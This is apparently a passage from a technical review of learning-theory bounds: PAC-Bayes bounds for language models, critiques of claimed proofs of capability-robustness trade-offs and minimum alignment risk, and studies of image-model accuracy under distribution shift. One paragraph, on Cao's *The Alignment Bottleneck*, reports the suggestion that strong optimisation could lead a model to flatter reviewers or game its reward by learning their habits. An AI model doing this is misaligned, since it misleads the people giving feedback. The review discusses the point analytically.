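A model can absorb a lot of information and learn nothing useful, so the inference is also wrong to assume that absorbing more makes a model more capable. Suppose a classifier memorises the results of 10,000 coin tosses. It must store 10,000 bits, or about 6,931 nats, and its training error is zero, but it is wrong about half the time on new tosses. The PAC-Bayes bound is informative here, since it allows an error of up to 59%.

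The opposite can happen too. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran study one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. Each input is a whole number, and the right answer is −1 up to some threshold and +1 above it. A learner that picks any threshold consistent with its examples needs fewer than 50 examples to reach an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the range of inputs is.

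Livni and Moran prove that PAC-Bayes cannot explain this success. For any learner, any fixed number of examples and any value N, however large, there is a version of the task on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the learner's error exceeds 25% or its KL exceeds N. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. A good learner's error rarely exceeds 25%, so its KL must sometimes be enormous.

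The learner has to switch from −1 to +1 somewhere, and the switch point depends on the examples it saw. On a long number line that point could be almost anywhere, so no prior can give much probability to every possible location. The KL therefore grows with the length of the line, although the task gets no harder. However, the difficult version of the task has to be tailored to the learner. If the input distribution is known in advance, a prior spread over a few well-placed thresholds keeps the KL small.

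Mutual information has a similar weakness. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) describes earlier proofs that, for some learnable tasks, mutual information can be arbitrarily large for every learner that picks a rule from the permitted set and fits its examples perfectly. One remedy is conditional mutual information, which pairs each training example with one the learner did not see and measures how well someone who knows the model could tell which was used. This is at most one bit per example, so it cannot become infinite.

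### Larger language models can have tighter bounds

For neural networks, PAC-Bayes bounds based on a model's parameters are often vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing better than guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the networks' very large number of parameters. Recent work on language models has found that larger models have better bounds, although this explanation implies they should have worse ones.

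Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound a language model's average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They consider training that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, which takes about 20 tokens per parameter. Write C for the information in the model per training token and V for the number of possible tokens. The main terms that the bound adds to the training loss are:

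- C × ln V, which is usually the largest;
- a multiple of √C that depends on how much the loss varies from token to token;
- √(2C), the cost of mixing a little random guessing into the predictions so that no single loss is infinite;
- the loss caused by rounding the parameters to a few bits each, which makes the model's description shorter.

In the paper's example, with 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9 and the four terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token. Adding the training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound of roughly 3.8. This bound is loose but far from vacuous, since random guessing would give about 11 nats.

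Finzi and colleagues calculated the bound for the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest model because rounding its parameters did not work properly. The bound fell as the models grew, partly because rounding did less harm and the loss varied less between tokens. With 4 bits per parameter, the largest term stayed constant because the number of parameters per token was fixed.

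They also used the fall in each model's loss during training to estimate how much information it had absorbed. The total grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as many tokens, would hold ten times as much information in total but only a tenth as much per token. The bound depends on the amount per token, so the larger model has the tighter guarantee even though it has learned more. This method gives only an estimate, because it does not produce a description from which someone could rebuild the model.

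*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) provides such a description. A student model generates many candidate training texts, and a stronger teacher model determines which ones the student trains on. A record of these choices is enough to rebuild the student, because anyone with the same starting model and random numbers can generate the same candidates. Recording each choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so the record is short when their predictions are similar.

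Measured this way, larger models needed less information to reach the same loss, and the record became shorter while the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. When model and dataset grew together, the record grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the bound became tighter. Part of the advantage may come from larger models' extra computation, and Qiu and colleagues think smaller models could be compressed further with more computation. The bound applies to the student, which only approximates a normally trained model.

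In another experiment, more information did make the bound worse. Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data the information term rose faster than the loss fell. The bound correctly predicted that the gap between training and test loss would gradually widen. The additional information was mostly memorised detail, so it lowered the training loss without a matching gain in capability.

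*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about size by counting a model's active internal features instead of its parameters. The bound for Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, beat random guessing with about 28,000 samples, while the bound for the much smaller GPT-2 Small needed about 55,000. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers used a smaller set of features for Gemma-2B, and random guessing is easier to beat for that model because its loss is higher (18.0 bits against 15.6).

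None of these language-model bounds covers distribution shift. Finzi and colleagues bound the loss on the next token when the preceding text comes from the training data, and they acknowledge that the quality of text the model generates may matter more. A total variation term can account for shift, but it can be large. In their example, which mixes random guessing into the model's predictions, the loss on one token can reach about 13 nats, so a shift with a total variation distance of 0.2 could add up to 2.6 nats. This maximum is more than the 1.8 nats the bound already adds, and it does not shrink as the model grows.

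## Published proofs of a capability-robustness limit, and what they prove

Several recent papers offer proofs that capability and robustness limit each other, or that every learner has some minimum risk. The first kind of proof has to show that no system can do well on both, and the second has to give a level of risk that no learner can get below.

### A limit on capability plus robustness

Tai's theorem concerns policies that control robots. Write X for the input and X′ for the same input after an attack. The policy takes action A on X and action A′ on X′, while an expert would take action A*. Capability is the mutual information between A* and A. Robustness is the mutual information between A and A′, minus the mutual information between A and the attacker's perturbation. Tai includes the subtraction so that a policy can't score well by copying the perturbation into its action. The theorem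 is

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X′)

H(A*) is the entropy of the expert's action, which measures how uncertain the action is before anyone sees the input. I(X; X′) is the information about the original input that remains after the attack. The policy affects neither quantity.

The proof relies on the data processing inequality, which states that a calculation cannot add information to its input.

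1. The policy's action cannot reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know, so capability is at most H(A*).
2. The policy computes A from X and A′ from X′, so A and A′ cannot share more information than X and X′ do. Their mutual information is at most I(X; X′).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting some of it can only lower the robustness score. Adding the limits from steps 1 and 2 gives the theorem.

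The proof is correct, but it caps capability and robustness separately and then adds the caps. Similarly, if a form allows 100 words in one box and 50 in another, the total can't exceed 150, but filling one box takes no space from the other. A tradeoff would follow only if the limit on the sum were lower than the two separate limits added together, so the proof doesn't support Tai's conclusion that within the budget "robustness is never free".

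A one-bit example shows the difference. The input is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the correct action is to copy it. Noise flips the input 10% of the time, whether it is 0 or 1. The expert's action has an entropy of 1 bit, and the noisy input carries 0.531 bits of information about the original, so the limit on the sum is 1.531 bits.

| Policy | Correct without noise | Correct with noise | Capability | Robustness |
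|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 100% | 90% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Copies it 80% of the time, at random, and otherwise does the opposite | 80% | 74% | 0.278 bits | 0.061 bits |
| Always takes the same action | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |

The copying policy reaches the maximum of both capability and robustness, so a developer who improved the unreliable copier until it made no errors would raise both scores. Tai proves more generally that a policy that copies its input reaches both maxima whenever copying is correct and the noise is independent of the input. Tai presents this result as evidence that the limit is achievable, but it is also a counterexample to the claimed trade-off between capability and robustness.

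The table also shows two oddities in the measures. The policy that always takes the same action scores zero for robustness, although noise never changes what it does. The policy that always takes the opposite of the correct action scores as well as the perfect policy, because the correct action can be worked out from the wrong one. Mutual information measures how predictable one action is from another, not whether either is correct.

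### The tests on robot models

Tai checked the inequality in 308 settings and found no violation. Of these, 252 were simulations with simple bell-curve data, for which every term has an exact formula. Another 48 used OpenVLA, an open robot model with 7 billion parameters, on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In the remaining eight, Tai tested a different kind of attack and sequences of ten actions.

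In the 48 OpenVLA settings, the sum of capability and robustness ranged from 3.6 to 10.6 nats. The limit averaged about 6,000 nats for the weakest attack and 2,900 for the strongest. The gap was thousands of nats because a camera image carries far more information than a robot arm's seven-number movement can express. With a gap that large, the check was almost certain to succeed, and the theorem didn't depend on it, since a valid proof already covers every case.

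OpenVLA is fragile. Tai cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which an attack that changed each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range cut the model's success rate from 95% to under 5%. The theorem doesn't explain this collapse, because it would have allowed hundreds of times as much capability and robustness as the model had.

Tai also ran a small test of success under attack, with six attempts in each setting. For the group of tasks about spatial arrangement, the results can be set beside the robustness scores:

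| Largest change to a pixel | Robustness score | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 nats | 5 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 1.35 nats | 4 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 1.37 nats | 2 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 1.46 nats | 0 of 6 |

The robustness score rose slightly while the robot went from nearly always succeeding to always failing. Six attempts is a small sample, and the scores differ by not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Still, a useful measure of robustness should have fallen sharply. When Tai applied adversarial training to part of the model, the score dropped to between 0.08 and 0.21 nats, possibly because the retrained model varied its actions less, which would lower the score even if attacks changed its behavior less often.

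A tighter version of the theorem counts only the information that survives in the output of the model's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers. At an attack size of 8/255, this lowers the limit to between 86 and 142 nats, of which capability takes up 5% to 9%. Unlike the original limit, the tighter one depends on the developer's choices. Compressing each image before it reaches the model raised the information term from about 87 to 156 nats on the spatial tasks. Because a developer can raise the limit by adding a defense like this, the limit cannot force a trade-off between capability and robustness. The proof of the tighter version also still adds two separate caps.

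Tai considers attacks that alter each input and excludes shifts that change which inputs occur. The theorem therefore does not give even a loose upper bound for a robot that moves from a laboratory to a kitchen.

### A minimum risk from an infinite KL term

Yao's "PAC-Bayes Alignment Lower Bound" is meant to show that no learning algorithm can bring the risk of catastrophe below some fixed level. The proof makes three assumptions:

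- The set of perfectly safe policies has measure zero under the prior. This means that it has no volume, like a single point on a line, so a random draw from the prior would almost never hit it.
- Every other policy has a risk of at least some minimum, ε_min, which is above zero.
- The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is finite.

If the KL divergence is finite, training cannot give any probability to a set that had none before. The learner therefore ends up with an unsafe policy, and its risk is at least ε_min. This reasoning is valid, so the result depends on whether the assumptions hold.

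Yao justifies the finite KL divergence by claiming that the PAC-Bayes inequality requires it when the dataset is finite. The inequality doesn't require it; an infinite KL divergence only makes the upper bound useless, and the policy can still be perfectly safe.

Suppose a controller opens a valve by an amount proportional to a single weight, w, and only w = 0 is perfectly safe. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, there is zero probability of drawing exactly w = 0. But some common training methods set small weights to exactly zero, so they could produce the safe controller from a finite dataset. That controller would have zero risk despite an infinite KL divergence from the prior.

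The assumption of a minimum risk is also doubtful. If opening the valve very slightly does almost no damage, a controller with a tiny weight is almost safe, and no ε_min separates it from the perfect one. A learner could then get very close to safety with a finite KL divergence. With a prior of standard deviation 1, narrowing the bell curve around zero to a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a KL divergence of only about 6.4 nats.

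Elsewhere in the paper, Yao assumes that a policy's safety error changes continuously with its parameters. Under that assumption, any perfectly safe policy is surrounded by others whose error is arbitrarily close to zero, which rules out a minimum above zero. Such a minimum is more plausible where even the slightest opening causes an explosion, but the lower bound still fails there because the method that sets the weight to exactly zero gives a safe controller.

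### Are safe policies really so rare?

Yao also offers a proof that safe policies have measure zero, for neural networks that must keep a minimum margin, the distance between inputs and the boundary where the network's decision changes. Yao adjusts a safe network's parameters in the direction that shrinks the margin, to show that unsafe networks lie arbitrarily close by. This works only if the network's margin is exactly the minimum. If the margin is twice what safety requires, a small enough adjustment leaves the network safe, because the margin changes continuously with the parameters. Such networks therefore fill a region with positive measure.

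Yao then tries to extend the claim from perfect safety to small error rates. One step assumes that every policy with an error below a given threshold also has an error below a stricter one. The reverse is true, so showing that no policy meets the stricter threshold does not show that none meets the looser one.

The paper's own simulation contradicts the extended claim. Yao sampled 50,000 linear policies at random and calculated each one's probability of causing a hazard. Of these, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold of 0.01, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none. At that rate, 1,000 random draws would have about a 98% chance of including at least one policy that met the threshold. A posterior spread over only the acceptable policies would have a KL divergence of 5.6 nats from the prior, compared with hundreds or thousands in the earlier examples.

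Yao presents the simulation as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare, and they could well be much rarer in large networks than among linear policies. Yao makes this point with a counting argument. If only one possible rule is safe, it is one of 65,536 rules when there are four yes-or-no inputs, and one of about 10³⁰⁸ when there are ten.

But the same count applies to any task with a single correct rule. Only one of the 65,536 rules answers yes exactly when an odd number of the four inputs are yes, yet a learner can determine that rule exactly from the answers to all 16 input combinations. Rarity would be decisive if developers chose policies at random, but training uses data to search for good ones.

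Yao replies that training follows a one-dimensional path through a space with a huge number of dimensions, and a typical path would miss a sufficiently thin set. The proof assumes as an axiom that training paths are typical in this sense. But a path steered towards a target is not typical. A marble released anywhere in a bowl settles towards the lowest point, although that point has no volume. The training path may still miss the safe set if the developer's objective leads elsewhere. That is the real difficulty with learning safety from examples, and geometry alone doesn't create it.

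The only link between risk and capability is Capability-Risk Scaling, in which society demands a lower error rate as the potential damage grows. Even if every step of the proof held, the minimum risk could be one in a trillion, and nothing in the proof makes it larger for a more capable system.

### A floor set by human feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a lower bound on risk. In the paper's model, a person has a target in mind, forms a judgement about it and expresses that judgement as feedback. Each stage can lose information. The learner sees only the feedback and the public context, and has to choose an action that suits the target. The feedback channel's capacity, C, is an upper limit on how much information about the target reaches the learner on average.

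Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each calling for a different action, and a wrong action costs at least L. With information measured in bits, the floor is

risk ≥ L × [1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M]

or zero if the bracket is negative. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can identify one of M possibilities from incomplete information. It takes log₂ M bits to single out a target. If the feedback supplies much less than that, the learner must often confuse one target with another, and each confusion costs at least L.

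With 1,024 targets, for example, the learner needs 10 bits. If a person explains the target completely 30% of the time and otherwise gives no answer, the feedback carries 3 bits on average. The learner is then wrong about 70% of the time, since its guesses are almost always wrong when it gets no answer. For 3 bits and L = 1, Cao's floor is 60%, which is fairly close to the actual error rate.

Cao combines the floor with a ceiling, the standard PAC-Bayes bound. Cao's contribution is to limit the KL term using the capacity C of the same feedback channel. For m training examples, the expected KL divergence is at most m × C plus several nonnegative terms. These measure how much the context reveals about the target, how much information unrelated to the target the learner absorbs from the data, and how far the typical trained model lies from the prior.

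As capacity grows, the floor falls and the limit on the KL term rises. The table shows both for 1,024 targets and L = 1:

| Capacity of the feedback | Floor on risk | Amount that capacity alone adds to training loss in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 89% | 0.19 |
| 1 bit | 80% | 0.59 |
| 3 bits | 60% | 1.02 |
| 6 bits | 30% | 1.44 |
| 9 bits | 0% | 1.77 |

The amounts in the last column don't depend on the number of examples, m. The PAC-Bayes bound divides the KL term by 2m, so m cancels and leaves √(C/2), with C in nats. Once the floor has fallen to 60%, the ceiling is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A developer who measured the KL divergence might get a much lower ceiling, because the true value can be far below the limit.

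The rising column only limits a term in an upper bound, so it does not show a downside to better feedback. Under the theorem, average risk across many distinct targets cannot be low when the feedback does not distinguish them. Reducing risk to 5% with 1,024 targets requires a channel that carries at least 8.5 bits, and each doubling of the number of targets adds 0.95 bits to that minimum. Richer feedback relaxes the restriction. C also describes the people who give the feedback, so the theorem does not imply that a more capable model is more exposed.

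Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get past the floor. This depends on the model's assumption that every case has its own target and the learner receives one piece of feedback about it, so feedback on other cases cannot fill the gap. If the same target applied to many cases, four independent answers of 3 bits each could supply up to 12 bits, and the floor would disappear. The conclusion is more convincing when people leave out the same thing every time, because a thousand reviewers who all overlook the same flaw give the learner no more information about it than one does.

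The paper also suggests why strong optimisation might produce flattery or gaming of the reward. Once a model has learned everything the feedback contains about the target, any further information it learns must be about something else, such as the reviewers' habits. This follows from the mathematics, but the extra information isn't necessarily harmful, because a model can memorise a reviewer's spelling mistakes without acting on them. Cao lists measuring the capacity of real feedback as future work, so nobody yet knows the floor for an actual system.

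Treating the floor and the ceiling as limits on the same risk also requires that the training data come from the mixture of targets that defines the floor, and that the loss the developer can observe match the true loss on average. Without these conditions, a low ceiling might apply to the risk of displeasing reviewers, while the floor applies to the risk of failing to do what they want.

### Favouring some distributions over others

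Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, proves lower bounds that do force an exchange. The exchange is between doing well in the situations a learner expects and doing well in the ones it doesn't. A learner faces one of several possible distributions without knowing which. Its prior gives each distribution a weight, and the weights are high for those it considers likely. For any learner, take the highest value of

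weight × risk

over all the distributions. The prioritized risk is the lowest that any learner can make this highest value.

A lower bound β on the prioritized risk means that every learner has at least one distribution on which weight times risk is β or more. Suppose all weights are at most 1, and a learner keeps its risk below β on every distribution with a weight of at least one half. That distribution must then have a weight below one half, so the learner's risk on it is above 2β. If β is 10%, a learner with under 10% risk on every distribution with a weight of at least one half has over 20% risk on some other distribution.

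An invented example shows why this trade-off arises. A forecaster arrives in a town where it rains either every day or never. Before seeing any weather, the forecaster gives the rainy town a weight of 1 and the dry town a weight of 0.25. Predicting rain with probability s gives a risk of 1 − s in the rainy town and s in the dry one. The larger of the two weighted risks is smallest at s = 0.8, where both are 0.2. Any forecaster with less than 20% risk in the rainy town, however skilled, therefore has more than 80% risk in the dry one.

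After one day in the town, the forecaster knows the answer and the tradeoff disappears. Majumdar's proofs show precisely how the tradeoff depends on data. One method is to pick two distributions that call for different answers and calculate how reliably a statistician could use the training data to tell them apart. If the two would produce nearly the same data, no learner can respond correctly to both. Another method extends Fano's inequality to many distributions at once. In one example, logistic regression (a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes), the bound halves when the learner gets four times as many observations of the same size.

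Majumdar also computed bounds for a simulated agent that searches four rooms for an object. There are 400 possible environments, some much more common than others, and the agent's prior concerns how uneven their frequencies are. After seeing some environments, the agent picks one policy from a fixed set of trained policies. The lower bound was higher when the set was smaller, so an agent with fewer options faced a stricter tradeoff. Adding policies to a set cannot raise the best achievable prioritized risk. In this sense, a more capable agent may be able to do better on both familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

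The theorem rules out a learner that does very well on every favoured distribution and also does well on all the others, when the data are too few to distinguish them. One learner can still beat another everywhere, since many learners are worse than they need to be. The theorem also concerns a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the true distribution, not between training and use. In Majumdar's setting, the training data come from the distribution on which the learner is judged. After a distribution shift, even unlimited training data may come from a different one.

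### When the training data leave the shift partly unknown

Kostin and colleagues study that harder case, in which the training data are compatible with several versions of U. They score a model by its highest worst-case risk across the compatible versions. No learning algorithm can guarantee a risk below the lowest score that any model can achieve. They work out the details for linear models.

A simple linear case shows how such a limit arises. Suppose a factory predicts the strength of its steel from several measurements. Humidity also affects strength, but the factory has always kept it constant. After a move to a new building, humidity may vary by up to 2 units in either direction. Each unit might raise or lower strength by up to 1, and the old data contain no evidence either way.

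If the model assumes that humidity has no effect, the move can add up to (1 × 2)² = 4 to its squared error. If it assumes an effect of 0.5 when the true effect is −1, the move can add up to (1.5 × 2)² = 9. Any assumption other than zero can add more than 4, so no learner can guarantee an increase of less than 4.

This rules out a guarantee below 4, but a model could still do better by luck. One that assumed an effect of 0.5 would add no error if the true effect happened to be 0.5. The limit also doesn't support the idea that a model must lose robustness to gain accuracy. Humidity never changed in the old building, so every assumption about its effect gives the same ordinary risk, and the factory can choose the safest one without losing accuracy. Varying the humidity during a few test runs would reveal its effect and remove the limit.

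## Accuracy and natural distribution shift in image models

Researchers have also tested many image classifiers on data that differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as a different hospital, a new camera or a later year, rather than because someone designed the data to make a model fail. In most of the early tests, the models that were most accurate on data like their training data also did best after the shift.

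### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks. They tested each model on new data from its training distribution and on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

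| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
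| Wildlife photographs (models without pretraining) | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training longer, changing the model's size or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. Even models trained on 1% of the images stayed on it. Miller and colleagues concluded that better ordinary performance reliably brings better performance under shifts like these. They left open whether this is the only or best way to improve performance under shift.

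### Lower error with a larger drop

The line is straight only on a stretched scale. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. In one of their simulations, the line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through zero. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy has a score of 1.28, so its predicted score after the shift is 0.7 × 1.28, or 0.90, which corresponds to 81.5% accuracy. The same calculation gives:

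| Ordinary accuracy | Predicted accuracy after the shift | Drop | Error after the shift ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 points | 1.2 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 points | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points | 5.2 |

As ordinary accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, error after the shift falls from 35.7% to 18.5%, but the drop in accuracy caused by the shift grows from 5.7 to 8.5 percentage points. At 99% ordinary accuracy, the drop is small again, although the shift multiplies the error by five.

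Effective robustness is a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy the line predicts. On this line, a model that scores 80% before the shift and 75% after it has an effective robustness of 2.8 points. A model that scores 90% before and 82% after has only 0.5 points, but it makes fewer mistakes under both conditions. Effective robustness shows whether a training method adds robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts but, like the robustness gap, it doesn't show which model is better for a job.

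### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the line. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The classifier's accuracy depends only on the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread, and this ratio is also its score on the stretched scale.

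Suppose the shift brings the clouds closer together, changes their spread and moves their centres in a random direction. The first two changes multiply every classifier's score by the same factor, which is the slope of the line. The random movement has little effect, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary.

This argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. If an opponent who knows the models picks the direction, the linear relationship can fail. In this example, however, the worst direction for any linear classifier lowers its score by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, the 90% model falls to 65% and the 70% model to 45%, so the more accurate model still has the lower worst-case risk. The opponent can reverse the order on a single test by choosing a displacement that targets the better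 model, since it may do little harm to the other.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found some shifts with no clear line. When they added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images. This fits their explanation that changing the shape of the clouds affects classifiers unequally.

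The most striking exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. The shifted images come from a hospital not represented in the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it considerably.

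On Camelyon17, ordinary accuracy therefore poorly predicts accuracy at the new hospital. The two don't necessarily conflict, because some models did well on both.

### Inverse correlations in real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined Camelyon17 more closely and did find a conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. They took ten versions of one network that differed only in their random training seeds, and retrained just the last layer of each with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every version, the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse at the new hospital, though their ordinary accuracy varied only slightly.

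To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers together, penalizing any two that relied on the same features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital rose with ordinary accuracy up to a point, then fell as ordinary accuracy rose further.

An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse correlations, but Teney and colleagues show how a study could miss them. When they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten versions together, the inverse pattern disappeared, because the models had almost the same ordinary accuracy but very different accuracies at the new hospital. Many researchers also discard every model whose ordinary accuracy is below the best, including those that could reveal a conflict.

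Four of five other datasets showed inverse correlations, to varying degrees, between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. On Waterbirds, the two usually peaked at different points in training, so a developer who chose a model by its ordinary accuracy would have passed over more robust ones.

These results show that higher ordinary accuracy doesn't always help. They don't show that the task forces a choice between the two measures, because the best published methods on Camelyon17, which use additional knowledge about the task, beat every model in the experiment on both. The conflict is therefore specific to one network design and one way of training it. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are.

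### Wrong labels and shortcuts

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that reverse the slope. They used satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut feature for the object in the picture, and they corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 networks with and without the corrupted labels:

- With clean labels, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together, despite the shortcut.
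- With corrupted labels and networks that had memorised all of them, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy.
- With corrupted labels and networks that had not fully memorised them, for example because training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together again, but less closely.

An experiment on coloured handwritten digits gave a similar result. The correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. In these datasets, the correlation reversed only when both the shortcut and the memorised errors were present.

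A network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the task, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Each has a small influence and does little harm under ordinary conditions. But a shift that pushes many of them in a harmful direction at once can overwhelm the useful features.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on error for linear classifiers in this situation. Suppose a classifier gives each nuisance feature a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each of these features by an average of 0.2 in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the classifier's score for an example before the shift is on the correct side of zero by at most 1. If the classifier uses 100 nuisance features, the shift has at least a 39% chance of making it misclassify the example. The chance is at least 89% with 200 features and at least 99.8% with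 400.

The number of features matters so much because the bound assumes their movements add up. If each feature moved in a random direction, most of the movements would cancel, as in the example of the two clouds. Sanyal and colleagues reply that a shift is very unlikely to have exactly zero net effect on the classifier, and that a slight harmful tendency is enough. This is true if there are enough nuisance features, but the slighter the tendency, the more features are needed.

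In Teney and colleagues' linear simulation, more data always raised ordinary accuracy, but when some labels were wrong it lowered accuracy after the shift, because a larger dataset contained more errors to memorise. They also doubt that collecting more data in the same way would prevent inverse correlations between the two kinds of accuracy.

The lower bound applies only to classifiers that use nuisance features. In the same setting, a classifier that ignored them could be perfectly accurate before and after the shift. The theorem therefore explains how higher accuracy before the shift can come with greater vulnerability to it, but doesn't show that it must. The satellite experiment used an extreme rate of corruption, so it doesn't show how often the slope reverses in practice.

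### What a pooled average can hide

An upward line can also conceal a conflict. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They used some models to choose the images and different ones to check the result. The table shows the largest group they found in each image dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

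| Dataset | Shifted test images | Images in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86 on the whole shifted test set and −0.60 on the group of 55,000.

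The overall trend can be positive even when the trend on three quarters of the images is negative. In an invented example, model B has higher ordinary accuracy than model A. On 77% of the shifted images, A scores 70% and B scores 68%. On the other 23%, A scores 40% and B scores 80%. B is about 8 points better overall, although it is slightly worse on most of the images. A correlation can therefore be strongly negative even when the loss of accuracy is very small.

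The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong and stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen images, so the groups were not simply the hardest images. The pattern in the chest X-rays held, though less strongly, when the models used to choose the groups had entirely different designs from the models used to check them.

Wrong labels in the test set are another possible explanation, because a better model should disagree with a wrong label more often. This might account for the 6% of sketches, but is unlikely to account for 77% of the X-rays. It is also unclear what the images in a group have in common. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the chosen X-rays, but also in 61% of the full set, so it barely distinguishes the group. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the upward line "is often" a product of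 pooling different kinds of images, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it "can be". The evidence supports the more cautious wording, since the size of the groups varied so much between datasets.

A related objection is that many benchmarks never test harmful shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and shows that the upward line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets the paper checked still showed the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of case these datasets may miss. In one collection of X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. A model that looks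 for the tube could miss untreated patients.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend benchmarks on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are not strongly positively correlated. This makes sense for testing whether a method resists shortcuts, but benchmarks chosen this way cannot show how often accuracy and robustness conflict, because the selection removes the cases in which they agree.

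Newer models that learn from both images and text did not show the reversals when Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested them without further training. Their accuracy on the ordinary images correlated with their accuracy on the selected groups, with coefficients of 0.62 to 1.00. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either set, or may already have seen both. Such models still make mistakes because of shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best model scored 37.9% on a benchmark of these mistakes.

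### A few shifted test sets are not the worst case

Accuracy on a shifted test set is an average over one new distribution, while worst-case risk depends on the hardest distribution in U. If accuracy on every distribution in U rises with ordinary accuracy, worst-case risk must fall. Upward trends on a few test sets cannot establish that accuracy rises across all of U, because U may contain distributions that nobody has tested. The satellite test comes somewhat closer than most to capturing worst-case risk, since Miller and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing region of the world.

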